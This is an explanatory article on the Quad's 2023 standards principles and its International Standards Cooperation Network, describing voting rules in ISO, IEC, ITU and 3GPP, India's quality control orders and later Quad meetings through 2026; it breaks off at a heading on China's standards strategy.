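# The Quad's Principles on Critical and Emerging Technology Standards and Its International Standards Cooperation Network

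## Technical standards, the bodies that write them, and the Quad

The Quad Principles on Critical and Emerging Technology Standards are voluntary principles on how to develop standards for technologies such as AI and telecommunications. The leaders of Australia, India, Japan and the United States issued them in Hiroshima, Japan, on 20 May 2023. At the same meeting, they launched the Quad International Standards Cooperation Network, through which their governments share information on standards work. Other organisations, chiefly ISO, IEC, ITU and 3GPP, write the standards themselves. Governments' formal power in these organisations ranges from a veto to no seat of their own.

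### What a technical standard is and why it carries force

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets requirements, methods or definitions so that products and systems work together, or so that people can judge them by the same criteria. For example, a phone from Mumbai connects to a network in Osaka because the phone's maker and the network's operator both built to specifications from the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP). These specifications cover the radio link, the core network and the phone itself. The rules in 3GPP (2026) require engineers to consider global roaming and the circulation of handsets when writing them.

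AI standards more often serve the second use. A February 2026 list of new work from ISO/IEC/ITU (2026) included two proposals on AI and road vehicle safety, one for definitions and concepts and one for general requirements. Definitions matter because a carmaker and a safety authority cannot compare test results if they define failure differently. Both proposals were for a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO/IEC (2026) allow committees to publish when the market urgently needs one. Two competing specifications may exist on the same subject.

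Standards are not binding in themselves, but outside pressures, including trade law, encourage their use. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A country that writes a different rule may have to defend it in a trade dispute. A WTO committee has also set six principles for deciding which standards count as international, including openness, transparency, and impartiality and consensus. ISO and IEC designed their procedures to satisfy these principles.

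Domestic law can add to the pressure to follow international standards. Any member of ISO or IEC may republish an international standard as its own national standard, which regulators and contracts can then cite. Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system that follows the relevant harmonised European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. Its developer may prove compliance some other way, but that is usually harder. In procurement, a ministry or network operator that requires a standard in a tender excludes every supplier that does not meet it.

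A company whose patented invention ends up in a widely used standard can also collect royalties from its competitors, possibly including those whose rival designs lost. ISO and IEC allow a standard to include a patented invention if technical reasons justify it, even if nobody can comply without using the patent. The proposer must first ask the patent holder for a statement that it will negotiate licences worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The parties then negotiate the price outside ISO and IEC. ITU applies the same patent policy.

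### ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have national bodies as members, one for each country. Standards Australia, for example, represents Australia in ISO. ISO and IEC have worked under a single rulebook since 5 October 2026, a change ISO announced to its members in May (ISO 2026).

A national body chooses its level of involvement in each committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote on all formal questions and contribute to meetings, while an observing member receives the documents and may comment and attend. Experts in a working group draft the text, and the committee revises it until the chair finds consensus among the P-members. The text then goes out as an enquiry draft, which ISO has usually called a draft international standard. All national bodies, including those outside the committee,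 may vote on it within twelve weeks.

The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. The second condition is often harder to meet. If thirty P-members vote and ten of them vote no, the draft meets the first condition but fails the second, unless at least ten other national bodies vote in favour and bring the negative share down to a quarter. If the national bodies of the four Quad countries cast the only negative votes, they can defeat a draft only when at most fifteen votes count in total, or when all four are P-members and at most eleven P-member votes count.

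A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If it needs changes, the revised text usually goes to another vote. Voting on a final draft lasts six weeks and uses the same thresholds. Most of the text has been worked out by then, so the chair and the secretariat matter more than a single vote.

The committee's chair decides whether consensus exists. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership alone judges whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. Even sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", though the objector may appeal. The secretariat, a national body that provides the committee's staff, draws up the agenda, prepares the drafts, compiles the comments with a proposal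 for how to proceed, and nominates the chair.

The chair has no vote and may serve at most nine years in the same committee. Both the chair and the secretariat must set aside any national position. The 2026 rules encourage but do not require secretariats to consider chairs from other countries, which ISO expects to support more balanced international representation. A national body can hold a secretariat only if it has adequate resources for the work, so a country that wants this kind of influence has to fund it for years.

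Opening a new field of standards work also takes a coalition. Two-thirds of the national bodies voting must support a new technical committee, and at least five of those in favour must intend to take an active part, so the four Quad countries would need at least one more to join them.

### ITU's telecommunication sector

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states, though companies and research bodies can join as Sector Members. According to eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability*, 194 states and more than a thousand companies, universities and other organisations belong to ITU. Its standardisation sector, ITU-T, publishes standards called Recommendations. Study groups draft them, and an assembly, which last met in New Delhi in October 2024, sets the groups' rules.

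Texts with policy or regulatory implications, such as those on tariffs or telephone numbering, normally go through the traditional approval process, as do texts whose scope is in doubt. Under the rules in ITU (2024), a study group first determines that a draft is mature. At least three months before the group's meeting, the director of ITU-T's bureau asks all member states whether the group may consider the draft for approval. The draft goes forward if at least 70 per cent of the replies are favourable, or if nobody replies. At the meeting, it is approved only if no state delegation opposes it.

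One state can therefore block a draft. A delegation with milder doubts can abstain, have a reservation recorded, or ask for up to four more weeks to decide. If a state objects, the draft returns to the study group, and if members still cannot agree, it can only go to the assembly. The consultation beforehand is much easier to pass, because ITU counts only the replies it receives. When ITU-T consulted its members on a revision of its alternative approval procedure, eleven states replied, according to a meeting document (ITU, 2024), and the United States was the only Quad member among them.

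That alternative procedure handles ordinary technical texts. ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023) sets out its steps, and according to ITU (2024), the edition now in force left them unchanged. Once a study group consents to a draft, states and Sector Members can comment during a four-week last call. If the comments raise only typographical errors, or there are none, the Recommendation is approved without another meeting. Substantive comments lead to a revised draft, which either goes through a three-week additional review or is decided on at the next study group meeting.

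At that meeting the group again seeks unopposed agreement. If it cannot reach it, the text still passes unless two or more of the states present object. But a single state can declare that the draft has policy or regulatory implications, or that there is doubt about whether it does. The draft can then move to the traditional process, where that state's opposition alone is enough to block it. Recommendations have the same status under either process.

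Company engineers write much of what ITU-T considers, and their comments can force a revision, but government delegations make the final decision. This both helps and limits the Quad, because any of its four members can block a text on policy, but so can any other ITU member state.

### 3GPP

3GPP is a collaboration between standards organisations, currently seven, and has no legal personality. It began in December 1998 with third-generation mobile systems and has since moved on to later generations. Three of the four Quad countries have partners in it. The American partner, the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), lists two from Japan, the Association of Radio Industries and Businesses and the Telecommunication Technology Committee, and one from India, the Telecommunications Standards Development Society. The other three partners come from China, Europe and South Korea.

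Australia has no partner in 3GPP, but a 3GPP list from March 2025 shows that it has an observer. An older page from ETSI, the European partner, titled *Observers*, names this body as the Australian Communications Industry Forum (ACIF). An observer may attend meetings and submit papers for information, but it may not propose changes to a specification, take part in decisions or hold a leadership post. Australian organisations that want a larger role have to join through a partner from elsewhere. The Australian Attorney-General's Department joined through ETSI, according to a 2018 3GPP membership list, though without voting rights in the group concerned.

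Everyone who takes part in 3GPP must do so through membership of a partner organisation. A company that belongs to one can register as an individual member of 3GPP, send engineers to the working groups and submit contributions, the written proposals that the groups discuss and merge into specifications. The groups try to reach consensus. If they fail, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast to pass.

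Each 3GPP member has one vote, but a large company can hold several memberships. The 2018 membership list includes AT&T under the American partner and a Belgian AT&T company under ETSI. 3GPP now limits each corporate group to eight votes through any one partner and sixteen across all partners, which is still a lot for one company.

In practice, members rarely vote on technical matters. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists well over a hundred elections of chairs and vice-chairs between March 2021 and May 2025, but fewer than twenty votes on technical questions or contested provisional agreements. Influence comes mainly from sending capable engineers to meeting after meeting with proposals that others can accept, so a company that sends few engineers has little bargaining power, regardless of its government's views.

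Governments have one way to influence 3GPP's specifications, which is through domestic regulation. If a country or region has its own regulatory requirement, the specifications must include it as an option, and the technical groups should not debate whether to accept it. A state can therefore have a national rule accommodated by making it law at home, but it cannot use this route to make other countries adopt the rule. 3GPP's partners turn its results into their own standards, and members use them as the basis of contributions to ITU.

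### The Quad and the Hiroshima meeting

The Quad is a diplomatic grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. It began in 2007, lapsed the following year and resumed in 2017. It has no treaty or secretariat, so its projects depend on officials in the four capitals who also have other duties. In March 2021, the month of the first leaders' meeting, it set up a Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021), issued at the leaders' summit that September, listed technical standards as one of the group's four lines of work. The others were 5G deployment and supplier diversification, horizon scanning for new technologies, and technology supply chains. The leaders also promised contact groups on advanced communications and AI, which would cover standards development and the research that precedes it. At the same summit they launched a general statement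 of principles on technology, which is separate from the 2023 Principles.

The leaders had planned to hold their 2023 summit in Sydney. President Joe Biden cancelled his trip because of the debt-ceiling crisis in Washington, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then called off the Sydney meeting, according to The Diplomat's *Instead of Sydney, Quad Gathers in Hiroshima*. All four leaders were due in Hiroshima for the summit of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, so they met there on 20 May with Albanese as host. The Quad leaders did not name China or Russia in their statement, although the G7 leaders named them at least twenty times in theirs. The Diplomat interpreted the Quad's omission as consideration for India. The papers the Quad leaders released that day included the Quad Principles on Critical and Emerging Technology Standards and the Quad International Standards Cooperation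 Network.

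## What the 2023 Principles say and what they commit the four governments to

The Principles fill two pages. After a preamble, the four governments set out their positions under three headings, which cover who should write standards, how standards should affect markets, and how standards should protect users. Most of the verbs are mild, such as "recognise", "welcome", "encourage" and "affirm". The text contains few specific duties, and the most detailed come from a WTO decision the four countries had already accepted.

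### Industry-led, consensus-based multi-stakeholder approaches

Under the first heading, the Quad governments commit to encouraging companies to take part in standards work, and say that standards should reflect what companies have learned from their own research. They also say that consensus should extend to everyone a standard affects, including governments, industry and citizens. A government that followed these clauses would help its companies' engineers attend meetings and let others help shape the technical content. A standards body that followed them would open its meetings, publish its documents and reduce obstacles such as fees and travel costs.

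In a footnote, the governments extend "industry-led" to cover the private sector, academia, non-governmental organisations, civil society and standards developing organisations. That includes nearly everyone except governments, so the term means little more than "not led by governments". A committee of university researchers would qualify, and so would one in which three large companies write the whole text, because the footnote does not require balance between the groups. The term fits ITU poorly, since state delegations make the final decisions there, but the governments did not name ITU or any other standards body.

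In the last and most precise clause under this heading, the governments support international standards that follow a November 2000 decision by the WTO's Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Committee. That decision, reproduced in a compilation by the WTO (2017), sets six principles for bodies that write international standards. The governments also support the WTO's Code of Good Practice, under which national standards bodies publish their work programmes and invite comments.

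| Principle | What a standards body should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Announce planned work early, make drafts and results easy to obtain in all WTO members, and allow enough time for written comments |
| Openness | Admit relevant bodies from all WTO members without discrimination, at every stage from proposing work to voting |
| Impartiality and consensus | Give them all a meaningful chance to contribute, favour no supplier, country or region, and try to reconcile conflicting arguments |
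| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulatory and market needs, avoid distorting markets or stifling innovation, specify performance rather than design where possible, and review obsolete standards |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating or overlapping with the work of other international bodies |
| Development dimension | Find tangible ways to help developing countries take part, for example through technical assistance |

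McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, call this arguably the committee's most important decision in more than twenty years. It matters partly because it affects which standards governments must use as a basis for regulation. Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards organisation ASTM, argues that the process behind a standard makes it international, whatever the name of the body that developed it. If so, a standard from an American organisation can count as international alongside one from ISO. UL Standards & Engagement, another American standards organisation, explains how it meets the six principles in a white paper, *UL Standards and Engagement's Adherence to the WTO Principles* (2024). A government that recognises only ISO, IEC and ITU as international bodies could support the same clause in the Quad's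 text, so the clause does not settle whose standards count as international.

### Interoperability, competition, inclusiveness and innovation

Much of the text under the second heading states preferences. The governments welcome healthy competition and want standards to promote openness and interoperability, which favours standards that let buyers combine equipment from several suppliers. On the day they issued the Principles, the leaders also announced support for a mobile network in Palau built on Open RAN, which lets hardware and software from different suppliers work together.

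The governments also encourage standards bodies to coordinate so that their work does not "diverge, overlap or result in duplication". This restates the WTO's coherence principle. To follow it, a standards body would check what others were working on before opening a project, and a government would not take a proposal to a second organisation after the first had rejected it.

The clause also discourages national variants of an international standard, and India had one when the Quad began this work. Synergia Foundation's *A Flag-bearer in Tech?* (2021) describes 5Gi, an Indian 5G standard that ITU had approved. Major vendors complained that it would require significant hardware changes, and some worried that it would cut India's networks off from those elsewhere. But some duplication is useful, because competition between designs can show which works better. The ISO and IEC rule allows competing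 specifications on one subject, and the Principles do not say when such competition becomes wasteful.

The last clause under this heading is about AI. The governments support "diverse and inclusive data sets", which they hope will encourage standards that take diverse views into account. The connection is weak, because using varied data does not add anyone to a standards committee. The clause is workable if read more narrowly. For example, a standard for testing speech recognition could require recordings from speakers with many accents, and require the developer to report who was left out.

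### Safety, security and resilience

Under the third heading, the governments say that standards should not help people misuse technology or harm its users, and that work on standards should take account of cybersecurity. They also say that nobody should use standards, "including voluntary ones", for forced technology transfer, which usually means that a government requires a foreign company to hand over its know-how before it can enter a market. A standard can do this by, for instance, requiring a test for which the manufacturer must give its source code to a laboratory with ties to local competitors. Even a voluntary standard can have this effect, because a ministry can require it in a tender.

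A government would comply by not citing standards that require more disclosure than a test needs. But the Principles do not define "forced", so a government that requires source code for a security review could deny that it is forcing a transfer. The four governments appear to have written the clause with Chinese practices in mind, though they did not name China.

The last clause is the other one that bears on AI. It says standards should give priority to "trustworthy characteristics", including security by design, privacy, safety and the management of unwanted bias. A standards body could act on this by setting out how developers measure whether a system makes more errors for some groups of people than for others, and what they must do about a large gap. The hardest decision left to that body would be which differences count as "unwanted", because most systems treat some cases differently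 on purpose.

### The 2021 principles and the White House summary

The Quad's (2021) general technology principles cover far more topics than the 2023 Principles, from supply chains to the exchange of researchers. They address standards in one clause, which uses almost the same words as the 2023 preamble but lacks the footnote on industry. The 2021 text is also more openly political. In it, the governments condemned the use of technology for "authoritarian surveillance and oppression", terrorism and disinformation, and supported freedom of expression. Synergia Foundation read the phrase on surveillance as an indirect criticism of China.

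In 2023 the governments mentioned democratic values and human rights only when recalling what they had affirmed two years earlier. A general clause on misuse replaced the one on surveillance, and a narrower clause on forced transfer replaced a complaint about "illicit transfer or theft of technology". Engineers in standards committees and governments on good terms with China would probably find the milder wording easier to accept.

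The White House's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Fact Sheet* (2023), issued the same day, differs from the Principles in two places. It uses "private sector-led" instead of "industry-led", and "open trade" instead of "free and fair market competition". The first change matters more because the Principles' footnote defines industry as five groups, including the private sector, while the fact sheet mentions only the private sector. "Private sector-led" describes American practice, in which private organisations write most standards, better than it describes practice in India, where the national standards body is statutory. The four governments agreed on the wording in the Principles, not the wording in the fact sheet.

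### Legal weight and endorsement

The four governments "commend these voluntary principles" to governments and organisations, which are to "consider and follow them". The four set no deadlines, reporting duties or budget, and assigned nobody to check compliance or hear complaints. A member that ignores the Principles breaks no treaty and faces no penalty. The White House called the Principles a "baseline" for how the members work together, which is a fair description because they give each government a shared position to cite to its own officials.

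The Principles are open to "all other nations", but no other state or standards body appears to have publicly endorsed them as of December 2026, and there is no known case of a committee using them to decide anything. In *Critical and emerging technology*, the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C) expects them to help shape standards in cooperation with "like-minded countries", a narrower group. A standards body has little reason to adopt them, because it can show that its procedures are fair by pointing to the WTO's six principles, which are more detailed and which every WTO member already knows.

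### India's quality control orders

India's mandatory certification rules are a good test of how much the Principles restrain their signatories. Under section 16 of the Bureau of Indian Standards Act 2016, the government can issue a quality control order that makes an Indian standard compulsory for a product. Manufacturers then need a licence from the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) to sell it in India. India had issued more than 700 such orders in around 100 sectors by April 2025, according to Fidelity's *US flags India's burdensome import requirements as trade barrier*. Many cover ordinary goods such as toys, footwear and chemicals, but some cover electronics and batteries.

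The United States and Japan, two of India's Quad partners, have objected. In its 2025 report on trade barriers, the US Trade Representative complained that BIS standards do not match international ones and that BIS develops them without consulting those affected, according to a summary by an Indian law firm, ELP's *Alerts & Updates* (2025). The report also listed compulsory testing inside India for telecommunications and IT equipment. The 2026 edition again counted the orders and domestic testing among India's trade barriers, according to DT Next's *US report flags high import duties, non-tariff barriers in India*. Japan raised a concern about the order on air conditioners at the WTO's market access committee, but the United States raised none there, according to India Seatrade News.

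India's government defends the orders as a way to protect consumers, make products more reliable and strengthen domestic industry, in a statement quoted in IANS's *DPIIT notifies quality control order to bolster supply chains, facilitate industry compliance* (2026). Kher and Jauhri, in a policy brief for the Indian research institute RIS, add that any modern state must protect its citizens from unsafe, substandard or deceptive products. WTO law supports much of this. RIS lists health, safety, the environment and the prevention of deception as legitimate grounds for compulsory standards, but not the competitiveness of domestic industry, which is the part of India's case that worries exporters.

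India can also answer that the Principles concern how organisations develop standards. They do not mention conformity assessment, the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a standard. A government could therefore follow every clause and still keep foreign goods out through slow or costly certification. The American complaints about consultation and international alignment are harder to dismiss, because the Principles call for consensus among affected parties and for the adoption of international standards. But these complaints come from a government that was negotiating with India over trade. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013) also point out in *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* that the agreement leaves governments some freedom in which standard they choose and how they use it.

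India has since relaxed parts of the system. According to a report on the digital newsstand Magzter, the government withdrew a series of orders and planned to tie new ones to laboratory capacity, after growing scrutiny at the WTO. The government had earlier aimed to bring 2,000 to 2,500 products under compulsory standards. In February 2026, the industry department (DPIIT, 2026) exempted goods shipped before an order takes effect, subject to a time limit for customs entry.

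In June it opened an easier licensing route for products covered by ten orders. Only manufacturers that supply a company incorporated in India can use it, and the department must first approve that company after a committee assesses the risk, according to ELP's *The Government of India introduces a transition facilitation mechanism* (2026). The Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, warned that the committee could replace factory inspections as a bottleneck, according to BasisPoint Insight's *India Quality-Control Reform May Ease BIS Delays, but Add Discretion* (2026).

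Even so, the orders continue. BIS's *Upcoming QCOs notified and due for implementation* lists a 1983 Indian standard for aluminium bars and rods as becoming compulsory on 1 December 2026. On 4 December, the Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam (2026) reported that electrical appliances now need the BIS mark and that existing stock can be sold for six months.

The United States has raised India's non-tariff barriers in talks on a bilateral trade agreement, which were still under way in April 2026 according to Rediff's *India, US to continue efforts to finalise interim trade deal* (2026). In those talks it can bargain with access to the American market, whereas the Principles give it no leverage and no forum for raising the barriers.

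### US policy on bias and inclusiveness since January 2025

The clauses on AI matched American policy when the leaders issued them. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a framework for managing AI risks. The framework lists the management of harmful bias among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, according to AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. The Quad used very similar wording four months later.

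President Donald Trump's administration told NIST in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST is revising the framework.

The United States could still support the clause on unwanted bias, because bias is not on the instruction's list of topics to remove and engineers also use the word for any systematic error. The clause on diverse and inclusive data sets is harder to reconcile with the new policy. An American official could still argue that varied data make a system more accurate, but would probably avoid the Quad's references to inclusive practices and "diverse views and voices".

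The United States does not appear to have withdrawn its support for the Principles, and it has no need to, because they are voluntary. When the leaders met in Manila on 17 November 2026, they promised in a joint press release to invest in "trusted" AI but did not explain what would make it trustworthy (Quad, 2026). They did not mention the Principles, technical standards, bias or inclusiveness. These omissions are weak evidence of a change of policy, since the release is short and leaves out much of the Quad's earlier work.

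## How the network works in ISO, IEC, ITU and 3GPP, and what it has done

The network grew out of the contact groups on AI and advanced communications that the Quad leaders promised in September 2021. When the leaders met in Tokyo in May 2022, the White House (2022) announced an International Standards Cooperation Network through which "like-minded allies and partners" would share information on standards work. It listed the network's aims as situational awareness, coordination and influence. It also said the Quad had already cooperated in ITU-T but gave no example. Officials may have been referring to the ITU-T assembly held in Geneva that March.

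When the leaders launched the network a year later, the White House described it more narrowly, as an information-sharing network that would help Quad members monitor more standards bodies and find work to do with their own companies. It didn't mention influence or allies outside the Quad. The Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet still listed all three aims, so the plan may not have changed. No country outside the Quad appears to have joined.

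### Sharing information and coordinating positions

Situational awareness here means knowing who has proposed what, and when the votes take place. ISO and IEC have hundreds of committees, and no country can send experts to all of them. If Japan has an expert in a working group and Australia does not, a Japanese official could warn the Australian government that a draft contains a test only one supplier can pass. Australia could then comment and vote on the enquiry draft, even if it is not on the committee.

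The warning would still have to reach the organisation that votes. Standards Australia and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) are private organisations, while India's BIS is a statutory body and Japan's member is a committee within the industry ministry. The Japanese and Indian governments therefore have more direct influence on their countries' votes than the Australian and US governments, which have to persuade a private organisation.

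Coordination could mean dividing up the meetings, agreeing on comments in advance, or backing one country's expert to lead a project. But four countries that submit identical comments look like a bloc, and other members may trust their technical arguments less.

### How many allies the four need in an ISO committee

To defeat an enquiry draft, opponents need more than a quarter of the votes. If 30 P-members vote, none abstains, and no national body outside the committee votes, that is at least eight votes. The four Quad national bodies would therefore need four allies, and all eight would have to give technical reasons.

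Votes from outside the committee can raise that number, because they count towards the total, but never above eleven. If eleven of the 30 P-members vote against the draft, only 19 support it, which is less than two-thirds, so the draft fails regardless of outside support.

| Favourable votes from outside the committee | P-member votes needed to block | Allies the four need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 8 | 4 |
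| 2 to 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 6 to 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 or more | 11 | 7 |

Passing a draft is much harder than blocking one. With the same 30 votes and none from outside, at most seven can be negative, so the four need 19 allies. Even a successful block may only delay a draft, since the committee can revise it and try again. Four countries that want a particular standard would do better to write a good first draft than to rely on the final vote.

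### Objections and elections in ITU

In ITU-T, governments can act for themselves. A single Quad member can block a text with policy implications, but it needs a second state to stop an ordinary technical text at a study group meeting. It would therefore only have to persuade one of its three partners beforehand, and a small network could be well suited to this.

The four could also stop a policy text earlier, when ITU consults its member states. Approval at that stage requires 70 per cent of replies to be favourable. If no more than thirteen states reply, four unfavourable replies are enough to block the text, since nine out of thirteen is just over 69 per cent. Turnout can be that low. The consultation on the alternative approval procedure drew eleven replies.

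ITU's elected leaders run the staff and set priorities, but they do not decide what a Recommendation contains. In 2022 member states elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as secretary-general and a Japanese engineer, Seizo Onoe, as director of the standardisation bureau. This was a good result for two Quad members, but it is weak evidence of coordination, because the ballot is secret and the White House mentioned no joint campaign in its summit fact sheets of May 2022 and May 2023. ITU held its next plenipotentiary conference, which elects these officials, in November 2026. The Quad leaders met in Manila that month and did not mention ITU or any candidate in their press release.

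### 3GPP and India's 5Gi

Governments have to work mainly through companies in 3GPP. They can pay for research and travel, explain which proposals worry them, and help engineers test equipment. The Quad has done some of this for Open RAN. In 2022 its members signed a memorandum on technical exchanges and test facilities, and the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists an online workshop for the people who run national Open RAN laboratories. These laboratories can test whether one supplier's radio works with another's software, and engineers can report the faults they find to the groups that write the specifications. Many of those groups belong to the O-RAN Alliance, an industry body separate from 3GPP.

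Companies will not support a proposal that harms their business just because four governments like it. Even within one Quad country, a network operator usually wants cheap, interchangeable equipment, while an equipment maker may prefer interfaces that make it hard for customers to switch suppliers. The four governments do have a common interest, since the largest suppliers of mobile network equipment, including Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia, come from outside the Quad.

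The Indian 5G standard, 5Gi, shows how far the members can diverge. Its designers wanted phones to reach more distant masts, so that operators could cover villages with fewer of them. ITU's radiocommunication sector approved it in 2021 alongside 3GPP's technology, but major vendors resisted it.

In December 2021, 3GPP and its Indian partner agreed to merge 5Gi into Release 17 of 3GPP's specifications. This gave India's work a place in equipment sold worldwide and spared operators a separate Indian version. The merger came before the network existed, and there is no public evidence that the other Quad governments helped arrange it. Through a working network, those governments might have learned of India's needs earlier, when 3GPP could have met them more easily. The needs would still have existed, because rural coverage matters more to Indian operators than to Japanese ones.

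### Standards and conformity assessment for AI

All four countries already take part in the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and IEC set up in 2017. ANSI runs its secretariat, and Japan has led its working group on use cases. Australia and India participate through national committees of experts, which decide their countries' comments and votes. The four could use the Quad to compare positions before a meeting, but they do not need it to participate.

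The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages AI. An organisation that follows it must adopt a policy, name the people responsible, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems and correct failures. Australia, India and Japan have each republished it as a national standard.

Conformity assessment against ISO/IEC 42001 is an audit of the organisation. The auditor reads records, interviews staff and checks whether the company follows its own procedures, but does not establish that a particular model is safe. A hospital buying a diagnostic system would also need test results for the system itself, such as its error rate on patients like the hospital's own. To produce them, somebody has to choose the test data, set a pass mark and find a competent laboratory. They also have to decide how long the result stays valid, because the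 developer may update the model a week later.

In its September 2024 summit fact sheet, the White House reported that the Quad's Standards Sub-Group had launched two Track 1.5 dialogues, which bring officials together with outside experts. One was on AI and the other on advanced communications, and their subjects included "frameworks for AI conformity assessment". The 2021 contact groups covered the same two fields, so the Sub-Group may have taken over their work. The White House did not explain how the Sub-Group relates to the contact groups or to the network.

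Under a shared framework, a buyer in Sydney could accept a Bengaluru laboratory's test of an AI system. The four governments would have to agree on test methods, on which laboratories are competent, and on when to recognise each other's certificates. Recognition would probably be the hardest to agree on, given the dispute over India's local testing rules. None of them appears to have published conclusions from either dialogue.

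AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, make assessment harder still. The same agent can be harmless with access to a calendar and dangerous with access to a bank account, so a test has to cover the tools and permissions as well as the model. In February 2026 NIST started an American initiative on standards for agents, which covers their security and identity. The Quad ministers did not mention agents in the texts they issued in New Delhi that May, nor did the leaders in Manila in November.

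### Secure software and government purchasing

The four governments have more direct power over standards when they buy software, because they can set conditions without asking a standards body. In 2022 they agreed to coordinate the cybersecurity standards they use in software procurement, with the United States leading the work on software security. In the Wilmington Declaration of September 2024 (White House, *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese of Australia*, 2024), the leaders promised to harmonise standards and certification for secure software development. The declaration's section on critical and emerging technologies does not mention the network.

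The leaders placed the software work under cybersecurity, so it is not evidence of what the network has done. It may still affect suppliers more than the voluntary principles do, because a company cannot easily ignore four governments that ask for the same evidence before they sign a contract.

### Standards in Quad texts of 2025

The foreign ministers met twice in Washington in 2025, on 21 January and 1 July (India's Ministry of External Affairs, *Quad 2026*, 2026). In January they issued only a brief, general statement. In July they announced a new agenda with four areas, including critical and emerging technology, but they did not mention technical standards in their joint statement (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement from the Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in Washington*, 2025).

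The fact sheet the ministers issued the same day, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *2025 Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2025), lists technical standards among the subjects on which the Quad would expand its work. The ministers described projects on Open RAN, farming and student fellowships, but none on standards. Their main new initiative was on critical minerals.

### The New Delhi projects of May 2026

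The ministers returned to standards in more detail when they met in New Delhi on 26 May 2026. They recognised in the Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting Joint Statement* (2026) that open network designs built on "sound technical standards" can improve security and reduce reliance on one vendor. They also promised three pieces of work on communications standards, digital identity and the standards workforce.

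The communications project will focus mainly on 6G, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Factsheet* (2026). This is a sensible time to start because 3GPP is still studying 6G and has not yet written its first full specifications. Companies that agree on requirements now can still affect the design, but in a few years they would mostly be requesting corrections.

For digital identity, the ministers planned a workshop to produce a technical "translation guide", because countries describe similar checks in different ways. Australia and the United States, for example, both grade how thoroughly a service has verified a person's identity, but they divide the grades differently. A guide could show which Australian grade roughly matches which American one, so that a company could serve both markets without repeating every check. The work is modest, and the four governments can finish it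 by themselves because it compares existing standards and needs no vote in ISO.

The remaining promise was a Track 1.5 dialogue on training people for standards work. It may prove the most useful of the three, because influence depends mainly on experienced engineers, whom countries cannot get from ISO or 3GPP. But the dialogue does not fund attendance at meetings, and the ministers announced no money for it.

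### Atlanta and Manila

The ministers met in Manila on 22 July and issued a short statement on Southeast Asia. The *Joint Press Release on Cooperation with ASEAN by the Quad Foreign Ministers* (Australian Foreign Minister, 2026) lists critical and emerging technologies as a priority but does not mention standards. The sherpas, senior officials who prepare the summits, met in Delhi on 3 September, according to *Japan-Australia-India-U.S. (Quad) Sherpas’ Meeting* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026).

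The ministers met again in Atlanta on 31 October, just before the closing session of a larger G20 meeting (Shalal, 2026, *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions*, Reuters). Their text, which Targeted News Service titles "Quad Joint Press Release on Economic Prosperity and Security", dealt mainly with economic security. According to *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans (Ld)* (Jha, 2026), the ministers said that work on mapping digital identity standards would continue, which suggests that officials had begun it. They also planned to choose priority countries for cooperation on 5G, 6G and Open RAN, and to explore work on radio networks that use AI.

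The largest sum in Jha's account was more than $85 million in technical and financial help for AI access, which the ministers intended to provide partly through a new Quad SI Accelerator. "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the US government's term for AI, and according to a footnote, the other three countries read it as artificial intelligence. The ministers did not say how much each country would pay or how they would distribute the money.

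In Manila on 17 November, the leaders affirmed the accelerator, which is meant to coordinate and fund access, deployment and technical help in the Indo-Pacific. They did not mention technical standards. Such a programme can still spread standards if its funders require recipients to buy systems that meet them, but the leaders announced no such condition.

### What remains unknown about the network

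The Quad governments appear to have disclosed more about their Open RAN project in Palau than about the standards network. For the Palau project, they named the local partner in 2023, reported commitments of about $20 million in 2024 and announced in May 2026 that Palau had selected suppliers that February. They do not appear to have published a list of the network's participating agencies, a record of its meetings, its budget or any joint proposal to a standards body. The ministers did not name the network in their July 2025 or May 2026 texts, nor did the leaders in Manila.

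The network may still be active despite this silence. Officials can exchange information by email and telephone without announcing it, and they have good reason to keep negotiating positions private. They may even be using the network to carry out the 6G and digital identity projects, but the ministers did not say which officials were responsible for those projects.

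## China's standards strategy and how far the Quad's approach answers it

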